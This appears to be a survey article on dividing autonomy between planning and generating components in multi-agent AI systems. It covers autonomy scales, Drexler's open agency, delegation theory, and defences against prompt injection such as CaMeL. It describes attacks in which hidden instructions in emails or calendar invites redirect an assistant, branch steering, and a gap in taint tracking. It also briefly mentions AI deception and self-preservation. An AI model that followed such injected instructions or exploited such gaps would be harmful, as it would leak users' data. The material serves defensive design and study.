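# Dividing autonomy between planning and generating components in multi-agent AI systems

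## What planners and generators do, and what it means to give them autonomy

A multi-agent AI system splits a job among several components, each with its own instructions. Most of these components are large language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. In many such systems, one component plans the steps and others produce what the steps call for, such as a paragraph, some code, an image or a figure from a document. This split lets developers give each component different tools, data and amounts of freedom from human checking. Developers and researchers disagree about which components should get that freedom.

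It is clearer to name the components of a multi-agent system by their jobs than to call each one an "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the word and compared two companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's covers systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. Either definition can fit a single model or a dozen models working together.

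*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user types "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". A planner turns a request into steps and picks the component or tool for each one. Here, it works out that the assistant must read today's calendar and then write to John Doe's address. A generator, which other sources call a "worker" or "executor", produces an output for one step. In this case, it turns the raw calendar entries into a readable message. Some systems add an evaluator, which would compare the draft with the calendar and either accept it or send it back.

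As Weber (2026) points out in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, a language model only produces text, so a planner, generator or evaluator cannot itself send an email. To use a tool, the model emits a call with parameters, and the surrounding system, which holds the passwords and connections, executes the call. Part of that system is the orchestrating program, which is ordinary software, with no language model in it, that runs the plan, calls the components and enforces the developer's rules. The planner decides, the generator writes and the orchestrating program acts. (Developers call the software and prompts around a model a harness.) When people say that a model "has" an email tool, they mean that the program will carry out the email calls the model emits. This distinction matters because the program can refuse a call, however persuasive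 the text behind it.

### One task in four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one model is both planner and generator, and it plans and acts in a single loop. Weber describes this as a reason-and-act loop, often written ReAct, in which the model reasons about what to do next, emits a tool call, reads the result and repeats until it judges the task complete. For the schedule, it emits a call to read the calendar, reads the entries, writes the email and emits the call that sends it. If the calendar turns out to be empty, the model can look for another one. The drawback of this flexibility is that the model makes every later decision having already read the calendar.

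Under plan-then-execute, the model commits to its steps before it reads any of the data those steps retrieve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of emailing someone the day's schedule, where the plan has two calls: read today's calendar, then write an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body left blank. The program makes the calendar call, a model fills in the body from the entries, and the program sends the email. One model can do both the planning and the generating. The two are separated by timing, because the list of calls and the recipient are fixed before the entries arrive. Text in the calendar can still alter the body of the email. And if the day's meetings are in another calendar, the plan has no step for finding them.

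A planner can also revise its plan after delegating, a pattern Weber calls planner-executor. Workers carry out the subtasks and return feedback, which the planner uses to update the plan and delegate again until it gets a satisfactory result. Suppose the generator that summarises the calendar reports two meetings at ten o'clock, one of them tentative. A fixed plan would send both to the boss, but a planner that replans can add a step, such as searching the inbox for a confirmation, and then request a new summary. The planner is still in charge, but its later decisions depend on what the generators report.

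The planner-generator-evaluator design adds a separate component to judge the generator's work. In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness of this kind for building software. Its planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. The generator builds the application one feature at a time, and the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and fails the work if it scores below a threshold on any criterion. Before each round, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what counts as done. The engineer who built the harness deliberately kept the planner from specifying technical details, out of concern that an early mistake would carry through to all the later work. For the schedule email, the planner would ask for a message that the boss can read in half a minute, the generator would choose the layout, and the evaluator would check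 each time and name against the calendar, though one email is too simple a task to need all three components.

### Why the calendar is a risk

Anyone who can send the user a meeting invitation can put text in the user's calendar. Content that someone other than the user may have written, such as web pages, incoming emails and shared files, is untrusted data. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such data, which a model then follows as if the user had given them. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query. A language model receives the user's request and the calendar entries as a single text, with no reliable way to separate instructions from content. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" and gives the example of a spam message sent to a user with an email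 assistant. The message contains an instruction to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The assistant reads the message to summarise it, then follows the instruction.

### Autonomy and authority

Autonomy is how far a component proceeds without a person's involvement. Authority is what it can read, change or cause through its tools and access to data. People often conflate the two. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes them, although it calls authority "agency". Its example is an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator as a tool, and so has a lot of autonomy but little authority. The reverse is an agent with many tools that stops to get the user's view before acting.

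Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the schedule, their five roles look like this:

1. Operator. The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request. The user opens the calendar, has the agent summarise it and sends the email.
2. Collaborator. User and agent share the planning and the doing, and the user can edit the agent's work or take it over. The agent drafts the email and the user rewrites half of it.
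3. Consultant. The agent leads, and the user supplies preferences and direction, perhaps with no way of taking over. The agent checks whether private appointments belong in the email.
4. Approver. The user comes in only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot clear or needs a signature for a consequential action. The agent shows the finished email and waits for a yes.
5. Observer. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all. The email goes out.

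Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability by sketching all five levels for one research request, with the same model, tools and environment throughout. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *A Survey on Agentic Security* with their own four-level scale, on which an assistant and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a human approves an action first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses Feng and colleagues' five roles to classify deployed agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to sort internally built agents by risk, and traces such scales back to one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea teleoperation.

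Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system, so a planner that calls a generator is the generator's user. That may be useful for engineers, but it can hide a lack of human oversight. A generator that consulted its planner at every turn would score low on autonomy even if no person ever looked at either of them. Counting only people as users avoids this problem.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) proposes five matching levels of authority. Each level normally includes the ones below it.

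| Level | What the component can do | On the schedule task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason and draft from supplied text, with no tools | Turns calendar entries that the user pasted in into an email |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Runs a script that flags overlapping meetings |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Reads the calendar itself |
| 4 | Write to outside systems where undoing is cheap | Saves the email as a draft |
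| 5 | Write to outside systems where undoing is costly | Sends the email |

The bottom row is open to dispute. In one of their cases, a public body sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. Safin and Balta put sending at level 4 there and count on the human recipients to catch mistakes. A mistake is harder to correct when a schedule that mentions a confidential meeting goes to the wrong inbox, so the level seems to depend on the action and its setting. As Safin and Balta stress, it does not depend on who approved the action, because human approval does not make a sent email easier to retract.

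They also adapt the five user roles, but their observer can intervene, whereas Feng and colleagues give the observer only an off-switch. A buyer therefore can't tell from the label "L5" whether anyone can stop one bad action without shutting down the whole system.

The two scales vary independently, and at least one product has a separate control for each. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes these controls for Codex, the company's coding agent. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop for permission. A user can combine read-only access with no approval prompts, which suits unattended runs. A user can also let Codex edit files in the working folder but require approval for edits elsewhere or for network access. A setting labeled as dangerous removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

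Even if the software allows both to be set high, Safin and Balta argue that a system should have only the authority its model can handle alone, because each step towards the observer role removes a chance for a person to correct an error. They place four sample systems on the two scales. The first has little of either, because a person feeds it text and carries the output away by hand, and it is hardly useful. The second can update official records, but only when a person triggers each step. The third scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter official records. The fourth files contracts from end to end with no sign-off on individual actions, and Safin and Balta consider it the hardest to deploy. They sketch curves linking equally workable combinations but have no measurements to support them, so the trade-off is a reasonable argument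 and not yet a finding. They add that a stronger model relaxes the trade-off because it leaves fewer errors for a person to catch.

Meta arrives at a similar rule by thinking about attackers. It advises giving an agent at most two of three abilities in one session, and requiring supervision when a task needs all three: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally. The email assistant has all three. Meta ties the restriction to whether anyone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, so a generally more capable model is not enough to lift it.

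### Different settings for different components

A system can give its components different levels of autonomy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the planning side has less authority. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes a plan mode in which the main conversation can only read. The main conversation hands research to a Plan subagent, a helper that has its own instructions and tools but cannot write or edit files. The general-purpose subagent, which handles code changes, has every tool that subagents can have.

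The dual LLM pattern, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit to Simon Willison, does the opposite of plan mode. The planner has the tools but never reads untrusted data, which goes to a second model that has no tools. On the schedule task, the planner would give the instruction to send the email without seeing any calendar entries. The second model would write the body, the planner would refer to it only by a placeholder name, and the orchestrating program would insert the real text when the email is sent. Plan mode protects the user's files from changes made before there is a plan to look at, while the dual LLM pattern protects the tools from whatever the second model has read.

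Autonomy can also differ between components. Safin and Balta describe a search tool for public funding in which one component turns eligibility criteria into executable rules and writes them to a database without anyone approving each rule. But the search component stops so that the applicant can correct the project profile.

### Four positions

Four positions cover most of the disagreement about how to divide the work. Some are mainly about harm and others mainly about the quality of the result, so evidence for one need not count against another.

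The dual LLM pattern gives the planner autonomy and confines the generators. The planner is allowed to act because untrusted text never reaches it, and the generators are allowed to read anything because they can only return a value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on current language models, and they accept agents that can do less. This approach depends on planners being able to plan enough useful tasks without seeing the data.

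On another view, the planner should only propose plans. However capable it is, its plan takes effect only after a person, or some other check outside the planner, accepts it. Plan mode in Claude Code comes close to this. The approach works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan.

Anthropic's software-building harness combines a loose plan with a free generator. The planner specifies what to deliver, the generator decides how to build it, and the evaluator judges the result. This design assumes that the generator, being closest to the work, can choose methods better than a planner could in advance, and that the evaluator is strict enough to notice when the generator chooses badly.

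The remaining option is to leave the work undivided and run one capable model in a loop. Among the 274 papers on agents and security that Shahriar and colleagues surveyed, single-agent designs that plan and act in one loop are still the most common, with planner-executor designs a substantial second. Products may differ from research papers. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers share one architecture, a reason-and-act loop that delegates to subagents, which is somewhere between a single model and a planner with generators. The best argument for leaving the work undivided comes from the engineer behind Anthropic's three-part harness, who observes that every added component rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

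## Theoretical arguments for and against separating planning from production

Some of the theoretical arguments for dividing up AI work come from people worried about systems much more powerful than an email assistant. They wanted to avoid building a single system that plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals, and thought an organisation of limited components could do the same work more safely.

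Eric Drexler, an Oxford researcher, is the main source of this idea. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) argued that advanced AI would arrive as a growing collection of services, each performing a task in bounded time with bounded resources. His model case is translation. A system that translates text could know more history and chemistry than any person without being an agent in any useful sense. Some services, such as self-driving cars, would be agents, but each would have a bounded job. Developing new AI services would itself be a service, so the whole collection could eventually do anything that a single general agent could do.

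Drexler treated planning as one more service and deliberately chose a hard example, military strategy. A commander would state how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given effect on the enemy, because he or she would not want a system to guess, and would ask for several good plans that respect that trade-off. Drexler thought there would be time for this because strategy unfolds relatively slowly.

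In a later essay, Drexler developed this into the open agency model. Generative models, which are planners in the terms used here, propose many different plans in response to a prompt. Other models criticise and compare the plans, and people choose one with the models' help. Agents with schedules and budgets then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate components monitor the results so that people can revise it.

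Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where the bounded task is making the reservations. One model might propose three itineraries, and another might point out that one of them has a forty-minute connection. The traveller picks one, and a booking component buys the tickets up to a fixed price, while the planner has no access to the credit card.

So the planner has no authority in this model, however capable it is. This reverses the dual LLM pattern, because Drexler is worried about the planner itself rather than what strangers might write into its input.

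Drexler's safety argument compares an open agency with a single agent. A single agent may defend its goals against change, and its plans may be hidden in its internal computation. An open agency receives its goals as prompts. Its plans have to be in writing because other components must act on them, and people can reject any plan that is poorly explained. Drexler does not assume that the components are well aligned, meaning that they reliably do what their developers intend, but he claims that an imperfect component does less damage in this arrangement. He accepts that a single agent is fine for driving or board games, which require fast decisions, and intends the open agency for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug.

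Drexler adds that he is dividing roles, not abilities, so large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. Much of the later disagreement depends on this distinction.

### Objections to the open agency model

Commenters on the essay thought the comparison was unfair to single agents. One correctly pointed out that a developer can also give a single agent a budget and a time limit. The orchestrating program enforces a budget by refusing calls, and it can refuse calls from one model as easily as from ten. The same commenter expected single agents to write out their plans too, and doubted that a written plan proves much in either design, since it may not accurately describe the computation behind it. Organisations with many parts are also not always easy to redirect; large corporations, for example, are hard to change.

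A smaller difference remains despite this objection. A developer can make a single agent stop for approval after planning, but once someone approves the plan, the model that wrote it gets access to the tools. In an open agency, a different component gets that access, along with the text of the plan. Any purpose the planner left out of the text is therefore less likely to affect the actions.

Another commenter doubted that choosing among plans gives people much control. A plan for an advanced task takes kilobytes of text. Even picking one plan out of four billion, far more than anyone could read, would convey only about 32 bits, or four bytes, of information about what the chooser wants. Picking one of three conveys less than two bits, and everything else in the plan comes from the planner. The commenter instead proposed repeated feedback, in which people compare two drafts, say which is better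 and have the model try again. The calculation somewhat understates the value of vetoes, since a one-bit veto can prevent a disaster, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a menu of plans puts people in charge.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) raises a similar concern from organisation theory, using the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even though managers still approve every decision. Drexler's planner may likewise determine most of what happens, even though it has no tools. Drexler proposes using diverse planners and independent critics, which helps only to the extent that they differ from one another.

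Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objected to the whole strategy because he expects splitting a system into services to go wrong in one of two ways. Either the parts fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful and are safe but irrelevant, or one part ends up containing a general intelligence, and making that part safe is the entire alignment problem. Richard Ngo had argued similarly in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

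Drexler replied that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument about collusion. In that argument, Drexler sets no limit on how intelligent a component may be. He relies on the other components not colluding with it, and argues that collusion among very intelligent systems is fragile under conditions that developers can quite naturally set up.

The disagreement is then about whether the parts fail independently. In many pipelines, the planner, generator and evaluator are the same model with different prompts. The evaluator can then miss a mistake without any collusion, because it may share the blind spot that caused it. Drexler asks for diverse and independent critics throughout his essay, so a developer who uses one model for every role has not built the system he describes.

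A supporter of a related architecture accepted that one part would be dangerously capable and proposed checking its designs against formal specifications. He did not mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is building a system that humanity could happily defer to forever.

Two of Ngo's other objections apply directly to planners and generators. First, he argued that many tasks cannot be divided cleanly between components. He gave the example of writing his critique, when he had to keep in mind a general impression of Drexler's ideas, built up from conversations and reading, and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. Second, he expected modules with roles and interfaces designed by people to perform worse than ones a system learns for itself.

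Ngo's other objection is about the overseer, the service that combines all the others. In a pipeline, this is the planner. The overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and would have to follow complex plans over long periods. If it had goals, it could use the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services as well, which leaves them disagreeing about how much the splitting reduces performance. Ngo also expected commercial pressure to remove the people who do the choosing, since a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

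### Scientist AI: a component without goals

If a capable component is dangerous because it has goals, one response is to build one without goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to explain what it observes, including what people say and do. Current models instead learn by imitating people and earning rewards, and Bengio and colleagues argue that both methods can produce deception and a drive for self-preservation.

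Bengio and colleagues suggest several precautions against goals re-emerging in the Scientist AI. The training objective would not depend on the real-world effects of the system's answers. Users could also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist. This matters for questions like who will win an election, since a published forecast can change the result. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power brings the system closer to it. If they are right, the system becomes safer as computing power increases, though they claim a hard guarantee only in the limit.

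The Scientist AI has three proposed uses: helping scientists, helping researchers build smarter AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on AI agents. The guardrail is the use that fits a pipeline. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm, and the system blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold people have chosen. For the schedule email, it might estimate how likely the message is to reveal a private appointment. In this role the Scientist AI is an evaluator, and it works the same way whether the planner or a generator proposed the action.

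Using the Scientist AI as a planner is riskier. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could turn it into an agent by asking what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, and feeding the results back in. Most agents already run in almost exactly this loop of reasoning and acting. Whether a system pursues goals therefore depends on both the model and the program around it, and a developer who uses a goal-free component can undo its benefit with a few lines of code. Scientist AI is also a research plan, and the case for it rests on reasoning without equations rather than on results from a working system.

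### How much discretion to give a generator

The arguments so far are mostly about whether a component should be free to act at all. Economists have a theory of how much freedom an agent should have. In this theory, a principal has the right to make a decision, but an agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't and would choose somewhat differently from the principal. The principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well, and can only decide in advance which choices to permit.

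Bengt Holmström, who wrote *On The Theory of Delegation*, introduced this problem in the 1970s. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) worked out the best set of permitted choices under more general conditions. They found that this set is a single unbroken range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

These economists wrote about people and firms. This report introduces the analogy between the planner and a principal, and between a generator and an agent. The numbers below come from the model, not from any AI system.

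Suppose the planner has to decide how long the schedule email should be, from 0 (one line) to 1 (a full page). The right length, θ, depends on how busy the day is and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, but the planner can't see the calendar. The generator reads the calendar and so knows θ, but it tends to write too much by a fixed amount b. If the email has length a, the loss is (a − θ)², so large misses count for much more than small ones.

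The planner has three options.

- **A fixed plan.** It orders half a page every day, the best guess without the calendar. The average loss is the variance of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.
- **Full discretion.** The generator writes θ + b every day, so the loss is always b². With b = 0.2, that is 0.040.
- **Capped discretion.** The generator chooses the length, up to a maximum of 1 − b. On days when θ is below 1 − 2b, the cap makes no difference and the loss is b². On busier days the email is exactly 1 − b long, which is too long for some of those days and too short for others.

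Under the cap, the quieter days contribute b²(1 − 2b) to the average loss, and the busier days contribute the integral of (1 − b − θ)² from θ = 1 − 2b to θ = 1, which is (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³. With b = 0.2, the average loss is 0.029, lower than under either alternative.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a rule for a well-informed agent that puts the cap at 1 − b. The cap should be the choice the principal would make knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind. With b = 0.2, the cap of 0.8 starts to bind when the state θ reaches 0.6, and the principal would then choose the average of the values from 0.6 to 1, which is also 0.8. Ball and Gao also point out that a more biased agent should get less discretion.

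| Bias b | Fixed plan | Full discretion | Discretion capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Full discretion does better than the fixed plan until the bias b reaches about 0.29, and capped discretion does better than both for any b between 0 and 0.5. At 0.1 the cap adds little, because the generator's choices are already nearly right. At 0.5 the cap has fallen to half a page and the generator reaches it every day, so the result is the same as under the fixed plan.

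A limit that binds only on the busier days keeps most of the generator's knowledge, which a fixed plan would waste, and removes some of the bias that full discretion would accept. This result does not depend on every state being equally likely. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a principal who faces a series of agents over time, with general distributions of the state, and finds that this kind of threshold is the best arrangement when the bias is small.

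### What the delegation model leaves out

The planner in the example knows b, but a real developer usually won't. Suppose the developer believes that b is 0.2 and sets the cap at 0.8, but the true bias is 0.4. The average loss is then 0.088, slightly worse than under the fixed plan. If the developer instead believes that b is 0.4 and sets the cap at 0.6, but the true bias is 0.2, the average loss is 0.040, which is no better than having no cap.

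The developer also has to know roughly which cases will come up. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) remove that assumption and judge each rule by its loss in the worst state. By that standard the cap gives no benefit, because the loss on every quiet day is still b², the same as under full discretion. They prove that no fixed set of permitted choices can beat the better of the two extremes, which is full discretion for b up to 0.5 and a fixed choice above that. The cap therefore helps only on average. A team can reasonably claim to know the average case after running the same pipeline for a year, but not when launching a product to users it doesn't know.

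He and colleagues find that randomness reduces the worst-case loss. Their best rule always permits one default action, forbids everything just above it, and sometimes permits a higher range whose limits vary at random. The gap prevents the agent from choosing an action slightly above the default, so it leaves the default only when the case for leaving is strong. By their formula, the worst-case loss falls from 0.25 to about 0.17 when b is 0.5, but only from 0.040 to 0.039 when b is 0.2, a reduction few developers would consider worthwhile.

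They also show that a principal who knows only the largest possible bias can design the rule for that bias, and that rule will still be the best one in the worst case. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) shows that the principal can let the agent choose freely in part of the range when the bias starts small and grows with the state. For example, if a generator is only slightly wordy on quiet days and very wordy on busy ones, the planner doesn't need to restrict it on quiet days.

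The model also assumes that the generator has read the calendar. Ball and Gao study an agent who must make an effort to learn the state. Such an agent has more reason to make the effort if it is free to act on what it learns, and the best rule may even forbid the choice it would make without learning the state. A language model does not work harder because it has more freedom, so the incentive argument probably doesn't carry over, but the prohibition might. A developer could have the orchestrating program reject any summary that the generator could have written without opening the calendar.

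The model's most serious omission is attackers. It gives the generator a steady and fairly harmless tendency, but a generator under prompt injection may produce whatever the attacker wants, so the rules should be judged by the worst output they permit. Under a cap of 0.8, an attacker could have the generator write almost nothing on the busiest day of the year, for a loss of 1, whereas the fixed plan never loses more than 0.25. An attacker would also care little about length. It would be reasonable to fix the recipient and give the generator some freedom over length and wording, because a bad choice of recipient can do much more harm.

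The model also has only one generator. In a pipeline, one generator's output is often another's input, so their biases may add up or cancel out, and an evaluator may catch some of the errors. The formulas above don't account for these effects.

### Applying delegation theory to AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds on Jensen and Meckling's 1976 theory of agency costs to explain how a component with no interests can still be biased. An AI agent doesn't want more leisure or a bigger department, as a human manager may, but its choices still diverge from the principal's. One reason is that nobody can write down an objective completely. Another is that the agent reads things the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page, and acts on information the principal would have rejected. On the schedule task, the bias b would be a gap in the instructions, and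 prompt injection would be an extreme case of acting on information that the user never saw. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for managers, doesn't work on an AI agent, but the principal can still limit the agent's data, tools and actions.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) does use payment, because it models an agent that secretly chooses which model to run and how many tokens (units of text) to spend. Its authors fitted their model to six pairings of openly available language models on two sets of test questions. A simulated buyer and seller using simple learning rules reached contracts close to those the theory predicts. The two papers are compatible if payment influences the company that supplies a generator but not the generator itself. A developer who runs every component in-house has nobody to pay and can only set limits.

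*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating every decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment, even if the agent is transparent and reasons ideally. When delegation is limited, an agent with somewhat wrong values can be worth using if it is competent enough. This agrees with the capped example, although the reasoning is separate.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the broadest treatment, though it offers a framework and not a formal model. It lists characteristics of a task that should affect how much to delegate, and two of these are missing from the economists' model. One is how easily someone can verify the result, since a delegator needs little trust in a component whose work it can easily check. The other is whether anyone can undo the effects, which also separates the top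 two levels of authority on Safin and Balta's scale. A squared loss ignores reversibility because it treats a bad draft and a bad sent email the same if their errors are the same size.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that generators can be too obedient. They borrow the idea of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions a worker carries out without thinking. Today's models comply with nearly anything that doesn't trip a safety filter. In a chain of delegation, a small misunderstanding at the top can therefore pass all the way down because no component challenges it. Tomašev and colleagues want components that can challenge an ambiguous request or ask a person to verify it.

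A generator that can only return a value cannot report the planner's mistakes, which is an argument against confining it so tightly. If the planner opens the wrong person's calendar, the generator may be the only component able to detect the error, but it has no way to report it. However, if the generator can send the planner messages, an attacker who controls the calendar text can send them too. The value of that channel depends on how often generators detect real mistakes compared with how often attackers get text into their input.

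## Designs that stop untrusted text from changing the plan

Security researchers mostly close the channel from generators back to the planner. They assume that anyone who controls what a model reads may also control what it writes, and they arrange the components to limit the harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' rule is that once a model has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Their design patterns follow this rule to different degrees, and none protects every part of the schedule email.

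### Four patterns applied to the schedule email

Under plan-then-execute, the planner fixes the two calls and John Doe's address in advance, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. A hidden instruction in a meeting invitation can still change the body of the email by removing a meeting, inventing one or adding a link for the boss to click, but it cannot add a call or change the recipient.

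The pattern protects only what the planner has filled in. If the user asks to send the schedule to whoever is running the ten o'clock meeting, the planner has to leave the address blank for the generator to fill in from the calendar. An attacker can then choose the recipient without changing the list of calls.

The map-reduce pattern has a separate model read each piece of untrusted data and then combines the answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. The model that reads each file can return only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be mistaken for an invoice. An attacker who can plant files could get the same result by planting a real invoice.

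On the schedule task, one model call per calendar entry could return a start time, an end time and a label from a fixed list. Ordinary software would sort these and write "10:00 to 11:00, client meeting". The planner would see none of the entries, and a malicious invitation could make its own time wrong but could not remove other meetings. The boss would not see meeting titles, because a title is free text and can contain an instruction. If a model writes the final message, the program has to check that every answer has the permitted form before that model reads it.

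The dual LLM pattern lets the planner issue its calls one at a time, because it handles untrusted values only by placeholder names. On the schedule task, the program might store the calendar entries as $ENTRIES and the version formatted by the second model, which has no tools, as $BODY. The planner then puts $BODY in the email call. An injected instruction can change the text behind $BODY but not the planner's calls. However, if the planner asks the second model to find the recipient's address in the calendar and sends the email to $ADDRESS, an attacker may have chosen that address.

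Code-then-execute goes further and has the planner write the whole task as a short program:

```
entries = calendar.read("today")
body = model("Format these entries as a short message", entries)
email.write(to="john.doe@company.com", body=body)
```

The planner writes this program before any component reads the calendar. The generator is the model call on the second line, which can only return text, and an injection can again change the body but not the address or the calls. Unlike a plain list of calls, a program can contain conditions and loops. It also shows which values each call depends on, so other software can check it.

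### Control-flow integrity

The property behind these patterns is control-flow integrity, which security researchers first defined for ordinary programs. For AI agents, it means that only trusted input determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it more exactly. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines each tool call from the values returned by earlier steps. A system has control-flow integrity if it always follows such a plan and the plan depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

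Under this definition, untrusted data can still influence which calls the system makes. Suppose the user adds "and copy in the sales team if I'm seeing a client today". The planner writes a condition that copies in the sales team only if there is a client meeting that day. An attacker who sends an invitation to a fake client meeting can then make the system send the schedule to the sales team.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. They don't count it as a violation, because the planner wrote both branches before the program read the calendar. Forbidding it would mean refusing every request that contains an "if". But a reviewer should assume an attacker can pick the branch, and should approve the plan only if every branch is acceptable, including the unlikely ones.

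### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

Control-flow integrity keeps the list of calls the same, but an attacker can still choose the recipient's address when it comes from the calendar. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, also protects the values that go into the calls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

The planner reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from untrusted text, such as a client's name from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model that has no tools. That model returns a structured value, which the planner never sees.

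The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. The policy returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.

For the schedule email, a policy could require that the address come from the user or a trusted contact list, so an attacker could not supply one through the calendar. Another policy could require that every recipient have permission to read the calendar entries included in the email. This would keep private appointments from outsiders, but it would also block the user's legitimate request if nobody had recorded that John Doe may read the user's calendar. Neither policy would prevent an attacker from changing the schedule that John Doe receives.

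CaMeL also needs more preparation than a reason-and-act loop. Before seeing any of the calendar tool's output, its planner has to write the code that processes it. So Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool in their tests.

Another drawback is that CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the call it applies to. If the user must confirm every email draft before it is sent and the planner omits that step, CaMeL blocks the email only after running all the earlier steps. Checks on single calls also work poorly for rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every support ticket it opens.

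Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, turns the planner's program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the steps between them. Software called a model checker then searches the map exhaustively for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner and requests a repaired plan. This feedback is much safer than feedback from a generator, because no tool has returned any untrusted text yet.

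To cover loops of every length, the advance check assumes that a loop may stop or continue after any round, so it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can only be checked when the program runs.

CaMeL's tracking also has a gap, which Peters-Gill and colleagues credit other researchers with finding. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no copy" and changes it to "copy sales" if the calendar shows a client meeting. If there is no meeting, the program doesn't change the variable, so it keeps its trusted tag. But its value now reveals that the calendar shows no client meeting, and later policies will treat that information as trusted.

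### Designs that let the planner adapt

A plan written in advance fails if today's meetings turn out to be in another calendar, unless the plan covers that case. Several designs are meant to let the planner respond to events while limiting its exposure to untrusted text. They differ in what information the planner receives after the task begins.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. In one, f-secure, the planner produces its steps gradually, and the system keeps untrusted results from reaching it. The planner could therefore respond to a result from a trusted staff directory but not to one from a calendar that accepts outside invitations. F-secure comes with a proof that untrusted results cannot influence later steps. However, it doesn't always check whether a call's arguments are trustworthy, so untrusted data can still affect what an approved step does.

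FIDES lets the planner read untrusted data but restricts what it can do afterwards. It gives the planner's context two labels, one for confidentiality and one for trustworthiness. Anything the planner reads can change these labels, and the system checks each tool call against them. On the schedule task, a planner that opened the calendar entries could notice that they were empty and look elsewhere. But its context would then count as untrusted, and the system would block any tool that requires a trusted context. If the email tool were one of these, the planner could find the right calendar but could not then send the email.

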